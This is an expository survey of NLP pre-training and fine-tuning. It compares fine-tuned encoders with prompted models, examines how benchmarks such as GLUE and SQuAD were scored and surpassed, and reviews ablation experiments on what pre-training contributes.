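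Supervised fine-tuning minimises the L_task of the GPT-2 argument, with the response as the output. Radford and colleagues had hoped that minimising L_all would also minimise L_task. In practice, developers first minimise L_all on trillions of tokens, then minimise L_task on a much smaller set.

Reinforcement learning departs further from the recipe of 2018, because nobody has to supply the right response. In its simplest form, the weights move in the direction

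(r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the request, y a response that the model wrote, r the response's reward, and b a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times, and only one answer is correct. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, b is 0.25. The correct response gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more probable, and the others get −0.25 each and become less so. The reward can come from an automatic check, as here, or from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer.

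The order and number of these steps can vary. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

Pre-training has changed little, except that it uses far more text. Fine-tuning has split into two steps. In the first, the developer does most of the adaptation once, for all tasks, and keeps the token-prediction layer instead of replacing it with a task head. The second, adapting the model to one task with labelled examples, is now optional, and the rest of this section covers when it is still worth doing.

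### Small fine-tuned encoders against prompted models

Encoders have improved as well. ModernBERT, released by Answer.AI and its collaborators in late 2024, has 149 million weights in its smaller version, slightly more than BERT-base. But it trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many as BERT, and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit. Its successors include mmBERT, which covers more than 1,800 languages, and Ettin, a family of models with 17 million to 1 billion weights. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a 32-million-weight Ettin averages 83.5 on the eight GLUE tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 79.0 for a BERT of similar size and 86.0 for the paper's own 31-million-weight model. The 149-million-weight Ettin scored 88.9, and a repeat of the test in *UltraBERT* (2026) gave 88.8.

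Even the older encoders perform well compared with prompted models on simple, well-known tasks. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the best F1 for each group and the range of costs for a million texts at January 2026 prices.

| Task | Labelled texts for fine-tuning | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Cost, encoders | Cost, prompted models |
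|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News (four topics) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBpedia (14 types of entry) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

Without any labelled reviews, Claude made fewer errors on IMDB than ULMFiT (about 3.6% against 4.6%, though the test sets were not identical). The encoders have only a small advantage on the other datasets, except AG News, and it took tens of thousands of labels to achieve. The costs exclude labelling and fine-tuning. Valdes Gonzalez also stresses the encoders' speed. They were clearly faster on the shorter texts, but on IMDB GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, faster than both BERT and RoBERTa running on two processor cores.

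Categories that depend on a coding manual are harder for a prompted model. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT on 170,623 terrorist incidents to sort them into nine types of attack. It was 75.8% accurate on a sample of 2,000 later incidents. Among the models he prompted without examples, Gemini 3 Flash did best at 65.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 61.0%, and the smallest models he ran on his own computer reached about 31%. ConfliBERT, an encoder pre-trained on text about conflict, had the highest accuracy overall, at 79.7%.

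Much of the gap comes from one category. Coders used "Unknown" for about a tenth of the incidents, and the three commercial models scored an F1 between 0.03 and 0.09 on it, against 0.61 for ModernBERT. On bombings, Gemini and ModernBERT both scored 0.95. Meher concludes that none of the prompted models matched any fine-tuned one. That is true of accuracy, but when all nine categories count equally, Gemini scores slightly higher than ModernBERT in his figures (0.602 against 0.580), because ModernBERT is poor at rare types such as hijackings. He tested the cheaper commercial models with a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

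Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found the opposite on average when they ranked ten systems on 14 test sets in English and South Slavic languages. GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3 and GPT-4o 2.4, both without examples, and the fine-tuned encoders came third with 3.2. These ranks don't show how large the differences in performance were. Most of the prompted models matched or beat the encoder at judging the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, but the encoder beat most of them at identifying topics and genres, which follow detailed guidelines.

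*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It replaces the predictors in 24 recent NLP papers with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a question and returns a probability for every possible answer. This is close to what OpenAI did with "very" in 2018. With a prompt alone, Jev beat the published result or came within half a point of it on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the published method had not trained on the paper's own labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Jev reached this level on five of the six test sets with binary judgments and none of the five with more than 300 possible labels.

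The researchers attribute most of the failures to conventions that a label's name doesn't reveal. In one hate-speech data set, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. Jev took the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Meher's "Unknown" looks like the same problem. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding sentences to the prompt that state the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points, while a full search for better questions using labelled examples raised them by 14.4.

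Šuppa and Kopčan then tested how much 500 labelled examples, plus some for validation, could improve scores on 13 of the harder tests. They measured how much of the gap between Jev's prompt-only score and the published result each method closed. For example, on judging the stance of social media posts, Jev scored 60.7 and the published method 81.2. An encoder fine-tuned on the 500 labels scored 69.8, which closes 44% of the gap.

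| Method | Median share of gap closed | Tests on which it matched the published result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities to the labels | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Searching for better questions for Jev | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder (mostly RoBERTa or DeBERTa) | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open decoder | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The fine-tuned Qwen, a decoder with 27 billion weights, did best, and fine-tuning it took about an hour on one graphics processor. The small encoder did about as well as the improved questions. The researchers mostly chose the tests behind these shares because Jev had done badly on them. They also tuned the encoders only lightly, so more careful tuning might improve their results. The comparison does not apply to someone who has no labels.

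The cost advantage of encoders is also shrinking. Jev's median price was $0.05 per 1,000 texts, or $50 per million, which is much closer than GPT-4o's price to Valdes Gonzalez's $5–33 for encoders. But an encoder's owner can still run it on private data and get the same answer every time. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed.

Many researchers fine-tune a model when prompting works poorly. *WildSEEK* (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT to find information-seeking questions in records of conversations, after prompting without examples gave unsatisfactory results. The fine-tuned model made 1,000 predictions in 11 seconds.

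Encoders can also classify text without labelled examples from the task. A developer can fine-tune one on natural language inference data, then give it the text as the premise and a sentence such as "This text is about sport" as the hypothesis. In *BTZSC* (2026), ModernBERT-large averaged 30% accuracy on eight classification tasks as a base model and 54% after training on inference data. A smaller ModernBERT trained to place related texts close together reached 68%.

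### Ruder's forecast and the download counts

Ruder predicted in The Gradient that language models would replace word vectors within a year. He was right about the direction and probably about the date, since BERT's weights were available within months and researchers were soon fine-tuning them for many tasks. He was less right about how people would use language models. He mentioned zero-shot learning only in passing, but many practitioners today send prompts to a company's servers instead of downloading a model.

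Download figures can't settle the date because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing pre-trained models, only started recording them in June 2020, almost two years after Ruder's essay. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses that record and lists the original BERT-base among the top models, so the method Ruder had in mind stayed popular for years.

It is harder to say how popular. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download counts, particularly for small models, which by present standards include BERT-base. Counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers, and cloud services keep their own copies. The report still found that the counts agree well with other available evidence of use, so they are probably a fair guide to broad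 trends. But a model that its owner offers only through a paid service has no downloads, so the counts can't show whether people fine-tune more than they prompt.

Popularity isn't a measure of quality either. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to code and papers. A classifier using features of the documentation, files and metadata could pick the more downloaded of two models about 86% of the time, though it did clearly worse on a different group of models from the one it was trained on. The data can't show whether good documentation attracts users or the developers of good models write more of it. Either way, an old, well-documented model can keep its users long after a better one of the same size is available.

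## What the benchmark scores showed

The "overwhelming empirical proof" that Ruder cited in 2018 consisted of records on benchmarks, which are data sets with an agreed way of scoring answers. Leaderboards rank the systems researchers enter. The records were real, but it is harder to say what produced them and how much a lead of a few points matters.

### How a leaderboard comparison works

Suppose two groups want to compare systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both groups train their systems on the same labelled examples, then run them on the same test examples, whose labels they can't see. They upload their answers to a server, which scores them against the labels and publishes the results.

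*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) applied this design to nine existing English data sets. For four of them, the test labels had never been public. A system's GLUE score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores, although one test set has 146 examples and another has 391,000.

GLUE's rules fix the labelled data and the scoring, but put no limit on the network, its size, or the text it trained on beforehand. The benchmark was designed to favour pre-training and to encourage models that carry knowledge from one task to another. It includes several tasks with few labelled examples because separate models without pre-training were expected to fall behind on them.

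One of the small tasks is RTE, or recognising textual entailment. In a sample item that OpenAI published with GPT, the first sentence reports that a woman stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch a match. The second is "A woman passionately wanted to watch the game", and the correct answer is that it doesn't follow from the first. The sentences share several words, so a system that relies on word overlap will probably get this wrong.

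*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a different kind of test, made up of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from a passage. One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A system that answers "under gravity" gets no credit for an exact match but partial credit under F1. Half of its words are right and it includes every word of the correct answer, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

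*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tests common sense about physical situations by having a system pick the likeliest of four endings to a short context. One context is "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles at someone as the music plays, or watches the dancers from the crowd.

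In SWAG's multiple-choice questions, the right endings come mostly from video captions, and an LSTM language model wrote the wrong ones. Zellers and colleagues trained four simple classifiers to spot the machine-written endings by their style, so that they could remove the ones that gave themselves away. They replaced the endings that the classifiers easily identified, and repeated this until the classifiers were close to guessing. People got 88% of the questions right, and the best models of the time got less than 60%.

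### The records of 2018

Peters and colleagues added ELMo vectors to an existing system for each of six tasks and set a record on all six. The last two columns of this table show how much of the remaining error ELMo removed.

| Task | Earlier record | Their system without ELMo | With ELMo | Error cut, against the same system | Error cut, against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% | 9.0% |
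| Inference (SNLI) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Names in news text | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% | 3.6% |
| Sentiment in five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% | 2.2% |

Adding ELMo raised the SQuAD score from 81.1 to 85.8. This 4.7-point gain closed 24.9% of the 18.9-point gap between the system without ELMo and a perfect score. The percentage is more useful than the point gain for comparing tasks, because a gain of two points means more at 90 than at 50.

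Ruder wrote that ELMo was often 10–20% better than the previous best, but this clearly holds for only one task, working out who did what to whom. His range fits better with ELMo's gains over Peters and colleagues' own systems without ELMo. Those gains are the fairer measure of what ELMo added, since the rest of the system stayed the same. On SNLI, ELMo beat the old record by 0.1 points, less than the 0.17-point spread between runs.

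GPT beat the earlier records on nine of 12 data sets. Radford and colleagues reported the largest gain, 8.9 points, on choosing the right ending for a short story. GPT's GLUE score, an average over nine tasks, was 72.8, against 68.9 for the best earlier system, an LSTM that used ELMo vectors and trained on all the tasks together. CoLA, the test of whether a sentence is acceptable English, accounted for 2.9 points of that 3.9-point lead, because GPT scored 45.4 on it and the earlier system 18.9. A different set of nine tasks could easily have given a different gap.

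GPT fell short of the record on sentiment, one paraphrase task and RTE. It scored 56.0% on RTE, well below the earlier system's 61.7%. Always giving the more common answer scores about 53% on the validation examples. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and Radford and colleagues thought that training on several tasks together would probably help. Later results support this. A version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks together scored 85.1% on RTE, compared with 70.1% for ordinary BERT-large.

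Devlin and colleagues then raised the GLUE score to 80.5 with BERT-large. The table compares test results on eight of the tasks with those of crowdworkers hired by Nangia and Bowman (2019) to do the same tests for *Human vs. Muppet*.

| Task | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| QQP (same question?) | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 59.5 |
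| QNLI (question and answer) | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 93.6 |

On SWAG, BERT-large scored 86.3% within months of the data set's release, compared with 78.0% for GPT and 59.2% for a system with ELMo vectors. Zellers and colleagues had filtered out only the cues that their simple classifiers could find, so it is unclear from the score whether BERT had learned more about everyday situations or was detecting subtler traces of machine writing in the wrong answers.

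BERT's best SQuAD score, 93.2, came from combining seven models that had extra training on another question-answering set. A single model with the same extra training scored 91.8. The top system on the leaderboard, which also combined several models, scored 91.7.

These gains still depended on a good supply of labels. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT-large with at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 labelled examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, 70.7 and 68.5 respectively. The last score is slightly below 70.0, the best at GLUE's launch.

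### Several differences at once

A leaderboard ranks complete systems, and the systems of 2018 differed in almost everything. If GPT scores higher than a system that uses ELMo vectors, the reason could be the network, the adaptation method, the pre-training text, or some combination of these.

BERT-base and GPT are the closest match, because Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as GPT. BERT-base averages 79.1 on the eight tasks in the table, and GPT averages 74.4. Masked language modelling may not account for all of the difference, because BERT also trained on roughly four times as much text. All the extra text came from Wikipedia, as did the passages in QNLI and some of those in RTE. This overlap can't explain the whole gap, since BERT-base was also 6.6 points ahead on MRPC, which consists of news sentences.

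Tuning effort differed as well. Devlin and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each task, while OpenAI described its own tuning as very light. BERT-large has three times as many weights as BERT-base, but on small data sets Devlin and colleagues also ran it several times and kept the best run. They submitted each model to the GLUE server only once, so they did not choose runs by test score.

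*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) attributes the progress on GLUE to larger models, more computation, more data, better architectures and more use of context. That is probably right, but leaderboard scores can't show how much each factor contributed. Measuring that takes experiments that change one factor at a time.

### The same model, run 2,100 times

Two fine-tuning runs with identical settings can give different results if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the task head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of three small tasks, once for each combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders, and 225 times on SST-2. The head has 2,048 weights, or 0.0006%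 of the model.

| Task | Training examples | Earlier reports for BERT-large | Best run | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

On RTE and CoLA, picking the best seed raised BERT's scores about seven points above its earlier results. On MRPC, BERT's best seed beat three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, though nobody had tried hundreds of seeds for those models. Starting weights and data order affected the scores about equally. One set of starting weights was the best on both RTE and CoLA and among the top three on the other two tasks.

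Those best scores overstate what BERT can do. They are validation scores, and RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Choosing the best of 625 runs therefore partly selects for luck. The standard deviations also need careful interpretation, because on the three small tasks some runs did little better than always giving the most common answer. Mosbach and colleagues traced these failures to vanishing gradients.

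Even so, the results make small leads on small data sets hard to trust. GPT's shortfall of 5.7 points on RTE is smaller than one standard deviation for BERT-large on the same task. Radford and colleagues did not report GPT's standard deviation, which could be different. On SST-2, which has 67,000 examples, BERT-large's standard deviation is only 0.3 points, so its lead of 3.6 points over GPT is very unlikely to be luck.

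### Test text in the training text

Some test questions may already appear in the billions of words a model was trained on. To check for this in the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues listed every eight-word sequence in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and counted how many of each test set's eight-word sequences were on the list. For common language-modelling tests, the share was between 1% and 6%, averaging 3.2%. The test sets' overlap with their own official training sets was higher, at 5.9% on average and 13.2% for the billion-word benchmark.

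The overlap between test and training data had a small effect on GPT-2's scores. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of the news articles in CoQA were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about three points higher on those, which raised its overall score by at most one point. The CoQA questions could not have been in WebText, because they were released after Radford and colleagues had finished collecting links. One of the 273 ambiguous-pronoun problems appeared in WebText in a context that revealed the answer.

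The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased question. Radford and colleagues recommended looser matching for future work. They had also removed Wikipedia from WebText to limit the problem. BERT's developers, however, trained it on Wikipedia, so its training data very probably included many of SQuAD's passages, though not the crowdworkers' questions.

These reassuring figures don't apply to the models of 2025 and 2026. Developers now pre-train on trillions of tokens, and test sets from 2018 have had years to spread across the web. The owners of the leading commercial models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't repeat the GPT-2 check. Hidden labels protect only part of GLUE. IMDB reviews are on the public web with their star ratings, so a prompted model's high score on them may include some recall, and outsiders can't tell how much.

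### Overtaking the human baselines

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch in 2018 to 83.9 in May 2019. To find out how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples, and their majority answers scored 87.1. By early July a system had reached 88.4.

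The average depended heavily on WNLI, the ninth task, in which a system must work out what a pronoun refers to. It has 634 training examples. No system had scored above 65.1%, the score for always giving the same answer, and Devlin and colleagues had excluded the task as problematic. The crowdworkers scored 95.9%, so the task wasn't broken. Their 30.8-point lead on WNLI added 3.4 points to their average, more than their overall lead of 3.2 points over the best system of May 2019. Averaged over the other eight tasks, that system was already about level with people, although people were still ahead on five of them. Within months other researchers had raised the WNLI score to 90.4% by generating extra training data.

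The GLUE team replaced the benchmark with SuperGLUE, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six that were difficult for BERT. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT system 71.5, and the team expected the gaps to be challenging to close. In January 2021, less than two years later, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score. By 2023 the human baseline was eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's, according to Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

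Declerck and colleagues argue that these baselines are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman ability. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 of the test questions, while the systems answered all of them. On yes/no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0 and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points, so the system's lead may be due to chance. Some of the labels are also wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes, but the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

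The human score on SQuAD depends on who measured it. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave an F1 of 86.8 in their abstract. *NewsQA* (2016) attributes a figure of 90.5 to them and reports 80.7 using another method, and the leaderboard in December 2018 showed 91.2. ELMo had already beaten the lowest of these human scores, and a single BERT-large model beat the highest by 0.6 points.

The crowdworkers also had much less training than BERT. On QQP, where they scored 12 points lower, they had 20 practice examples and BERT had 364,000. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the official labels, so BERT's advantage there came partly from learning the labellers' habits. When they compared scores on only the examples where all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. That comparison somewhat favours people because it drops the examples they found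 confusing.

### Whether nine tasks can stand for language

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise an objection to GLUE that better baselines would not answer. They think it has a problem with construct validity, which is how well a test captures what people use it to measure, in this case language understanding. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compares this problem to one in a children's book, where the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms for tall things and for carrots, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

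Their main argument is that a test of general understanding should start from a theory of what understanding involves and choose tasks to cover it, whereas GLUE used existing data sets that the field found interesting. For SuperGLUE, the team received about 30 proposals and rejected many because they had licensing problems or awkward formats, or because models already did too well on them. Raji and colleagues describe this as GLUE's selection process, but the details match the SuperGLUE paper. The resulting tasks are all English text. They mix knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit, and they omit pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Raji and colleagues think more tasks would not help, because no finite collection can cover an open-ended ability.

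They also object to how others use the scores. Microsoft called DeBERTa's result "an important milestone toward general AI", which goes far beyond what eight English tasks could establish.

The best reply is that researchers can use a benchmark to compare methods without treating it as a sample of all language. The GLUE paper describes its target as good performance on a limited set of tasks, using methods similar to existing ones. Different groups created the data sets, without GPT or BERT in mind. When one pre-trained model does better on nearly all of them, it is good evidence that the model's knowledge transfers, whatever the tasks leave out. Raji and colleagues largely accept this. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they agree that GLUE can show whether a model's performance carries over between its tasks.

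The reply supports the claim that one set of weights helps many tasks, but not the claim that the models understand language. GLUE provided evidence against the second claim. In addition to its nine tasks, it included 1,100 test pairs that check specific points of grammar, logic and knowledge. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect result is 1, people scored 0.80 on these pairs. In July 2019, when the best system had already passed the human GLUE score, the best result on them was 0.42.

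## Experiments that change the pre-training

To measure what pre-training contributes, researchers keep the network and the downstream task the same and change only the pre-training. They omit it, change its prediction task, or run it on different text. The results confirm that pre-training helps a great deal, but they fit less well with the usual explanation that the model brings a broad knowledge of language to its new task.

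### With and without pre-training

When OpenAI trained GPT's network on eight GLUE tasks from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. OpenAI also pre-trained an LSTM and fine-tuned it the same way, which gives a rough idea of how much the Transformer itself mattered.

| Task | Training examples | GPT | Same network, no pre-training | Pre-trained LSTM |
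|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,000 | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 |
| QQP | 363,000 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 |
| MRPC | 3,500 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Average | | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 |

STS-B alone accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points, and the other seven tasks lost 9.5 points on average. The loss isn't simply related to the number of labels. QNLI has 108,000 examples and lost 16.9 points, while MRPC has 3,500 and lost 2.9. The pre-trained LSTM beat the Transformer without pre-training on every task except MNLI, so pre-training mostly mattered more than the choice of network. Some of the gap may come from the training schedule. Kaiming He and colleagues found in vision that a network starting from random weights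 needs far more training steps, and OpenAI doesn't mention giving the Transformer without pre-training extra time.

OpenAI also tested transferring only part of the pre-trained GPT, starting with the word vectors and adding one layer at a time. Every added layer improved the result on MNLI and on RACE, a set of questions from school English exams, so pre-training provides more than good word vectors. On MNLI, transferring all 12 layers raised the score by up to nine points.

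Howard and Ruder similarly compared ULMFiT with and without its first stage, pre-training on Wikipedia. On TREC-6, which has about 5,500 questions, pre-training cut the validation error from 10.67% to 5.69%. On IMdb's 25,000 reviews the error fell from 5.63% to 5.00%, and on AG's 120,000 news articles only from 5.52% to 5.38%. On the held-out data, the model made about 27 fewer mistakes on 550 questions, 16 fewer on 2,500 reviews and 17 fewer on 12,000 articles. The difference on AG is small enough to be chance.

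The IMDb error without pre-training is surprisingly low, given that a classifier trained from scratch got 9.93% of the same reviews wrong in another of Howard and Ruder's comparisons. They don't explain the difference, but the version without Wikipedia probably still went through ULMFiT's second stage, which trains on the reviews themselves. If so, most of the improvement over training from scratch came from that stage, not from Wikipedia.

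Pre-training on Wikipedia seems to matter more when labels are very scarce. Howard and Ruder gave ULMFiT 100 labelled examples and measured how many labels a network trained from scratch needed to match it. They ran ULMFiT's second stage either on the text of those 100 examples alone or on that text plus the rest of the task's text with its labels removed.

| Data set | Labels needed from scratch to match ULMFiT with 100 labels | The same, when ULMFiT also had unlabelled task text |
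|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 1,000 | 10,000 (with 50,000 reviews) |
| AG | 2,000 | 5,000 (with 100,000 articles) |

On TREC-6 the unlabelled text made little difference, because the questions are short and there are few of them. All the networks used the same settings, which Howard and Ruder had tuned for ULMFiT on IMDb, so a better-tuned baseline might have needed fewer labels.

Raffel and colleagues' 2019 study of T5, Google's encoder-decoder, covers a wider range of tasks. Without pre-training, T5's GLUE average fell from 83.3 to 66.2 and its SQuAD F1 from 80.9 to 50.3. Its score for English-to-French translation, which has tens of millions of sentence pairs for training, barely changed (39.82 BLEU with pre-training, 39.77 without). Kaiming He and colleagues found the same pattern in object detection.

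### The prediction task and the network

BERT-base beat GPT, but it had a different objective and four times as much text. To separate these effects, Devlin and colleagues pre-trained BERT-base again as a left-to-right language model, with the same text and fine-tuning. They also tried masked prediction without the next-sentence task.

| Pre-training of BERT-base | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
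|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens and next sentence | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked tokens only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, plus a new two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

On MNLI the left-to-right version scored about the same as GPT (82.1 against 81.8), so the extra text probably did little and the masked objective explains most of BERT's lead. On SQuAD the masked objective was ten points ahead, but much of that gap has little to do with what the model learned in pre-training. Devlin and colleagues kept the left-to-right restriction during fine-tuning because lifting it made results worse, so the model had to decide whether an answer starts at a given word without access to the words after it. Adding a new LSTM that runs over the passage in both directions closed seven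 of the ten points.

The nine-point gap on MRPC is harder to interpret because, as Dodge and colleagues found, the random seed alone can change BERT-large's score on this small task by several points. On the other three tasks, the two objectives were within two points of each other. The next-sentence task helped mainly on QNLI, where it added 3.5 points.

The T5 study compared pre-training objectives in an encoder-decoder, whose encoder always has access to the whole input. Filling in masked words, as BERT does, led to a GLUE average of 83.0 and a SQuAD F1 of 80.7. Next-word prediction, which continues a text from a given beginning, led to 80.7 and 78.0. Putting shuffled words back in order led to only 73.2 and 67.6, still far above no pre-training. With the restriction on context removed, next-word prediction was less than three points behind masking on SQuAD, so the choice between those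 two objectives matters less than BERT's own comparison suggests. A badly chosen objective, however, can lose more than half of the benefit of pre-training on GLUE.

Network size had a larger effect. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained versions of BERT with 3 to 24 layers and averaged five fine-tuning runs for each. From the smallest to the largest, perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI and from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC. A much bigger network can help even on a task with a few thousand labels, like MRPC, if it has had enough pre-training. Howard and Ruder also got worse results when they replaced ULMFiT's language model with a plainer one that lacked its safeguards against overfitting. The error rose from 5.69% to 7.41% on TREC-6, but only from 5.38% to 5.76% on AG.

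The benefit of pre-training doesn't depend on self-attention either. *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compares pre-trained Transformers with pre-trained convolutional networks, which combine each word with a few of its neighbours. On eight tasks, the convolutional networks were competitive and sometimes better. Tay and colleagues argue that researchers should judge advances in pre-training and network design separately.

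### Pre-training on the task's own text

If pre-training transfers broad knowledge of language, a model pre-trained on only a few megabytes of film reviews or news should do much worse than one pre-trained on Wikipedia. Krishna, Garg and colleagues tested this on ten classification data sets in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022). They pre-trained a network on the training text of one data set, without its labels, and then fine-tuned it on the same text with the labels. Most experiments used ELECTRA-small, an encoder with 14 million weights. In ELECTRA's pre-training, a helper network fills in masked words and the encoder learns to identify the wrong guesses.

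The table shows six of the ten data sets and two harder tasks. The standard model had trained on about 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. For each classification data set, Krishna and colleagues also pre-trained a model on a random piece of Wikipedia of the same size.

| Task | Size of its text | No pre-training | Its own text | Same amount of Wikipedia | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
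| AG News (topic) | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| QQP (same question?) | 43 MB | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 139 MB | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Discovery (linking phrases) | 293 MB | 17.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 461 MB | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| SQuAD | 19 MB | 15.8 | 63.0 | | 76.0 |
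| SWAG | 22 MB | 27.6 | 60.6 | | 73.8 |

With ELECTRA, pre-training on the task's own text beat standard pre-training on seven of the ten classification data sets. With RoBERTa-base, which has about eight times as many weights, it won on five. All seven of ELECTRA's wins were by less than a point, and another of Krishna and colleagues' experiments suggests that such margins mean little. They split QQP at random into halves A and B, pre-trained a model on each, and fine-tuned each model on each half separately. The model pre-trained on A scored 84.3 and 84.8, and the one pre-trained on B scored 88.7 and 88.4. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the pre-training data has more influence than the fine-tuning data. But two random halves of one data set should be almost equally useful, so the four-point gap is more likely to be luck in a single pre-training run. It is safer to say that the two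 kinds of pre-training tied on most of the classification tasks.

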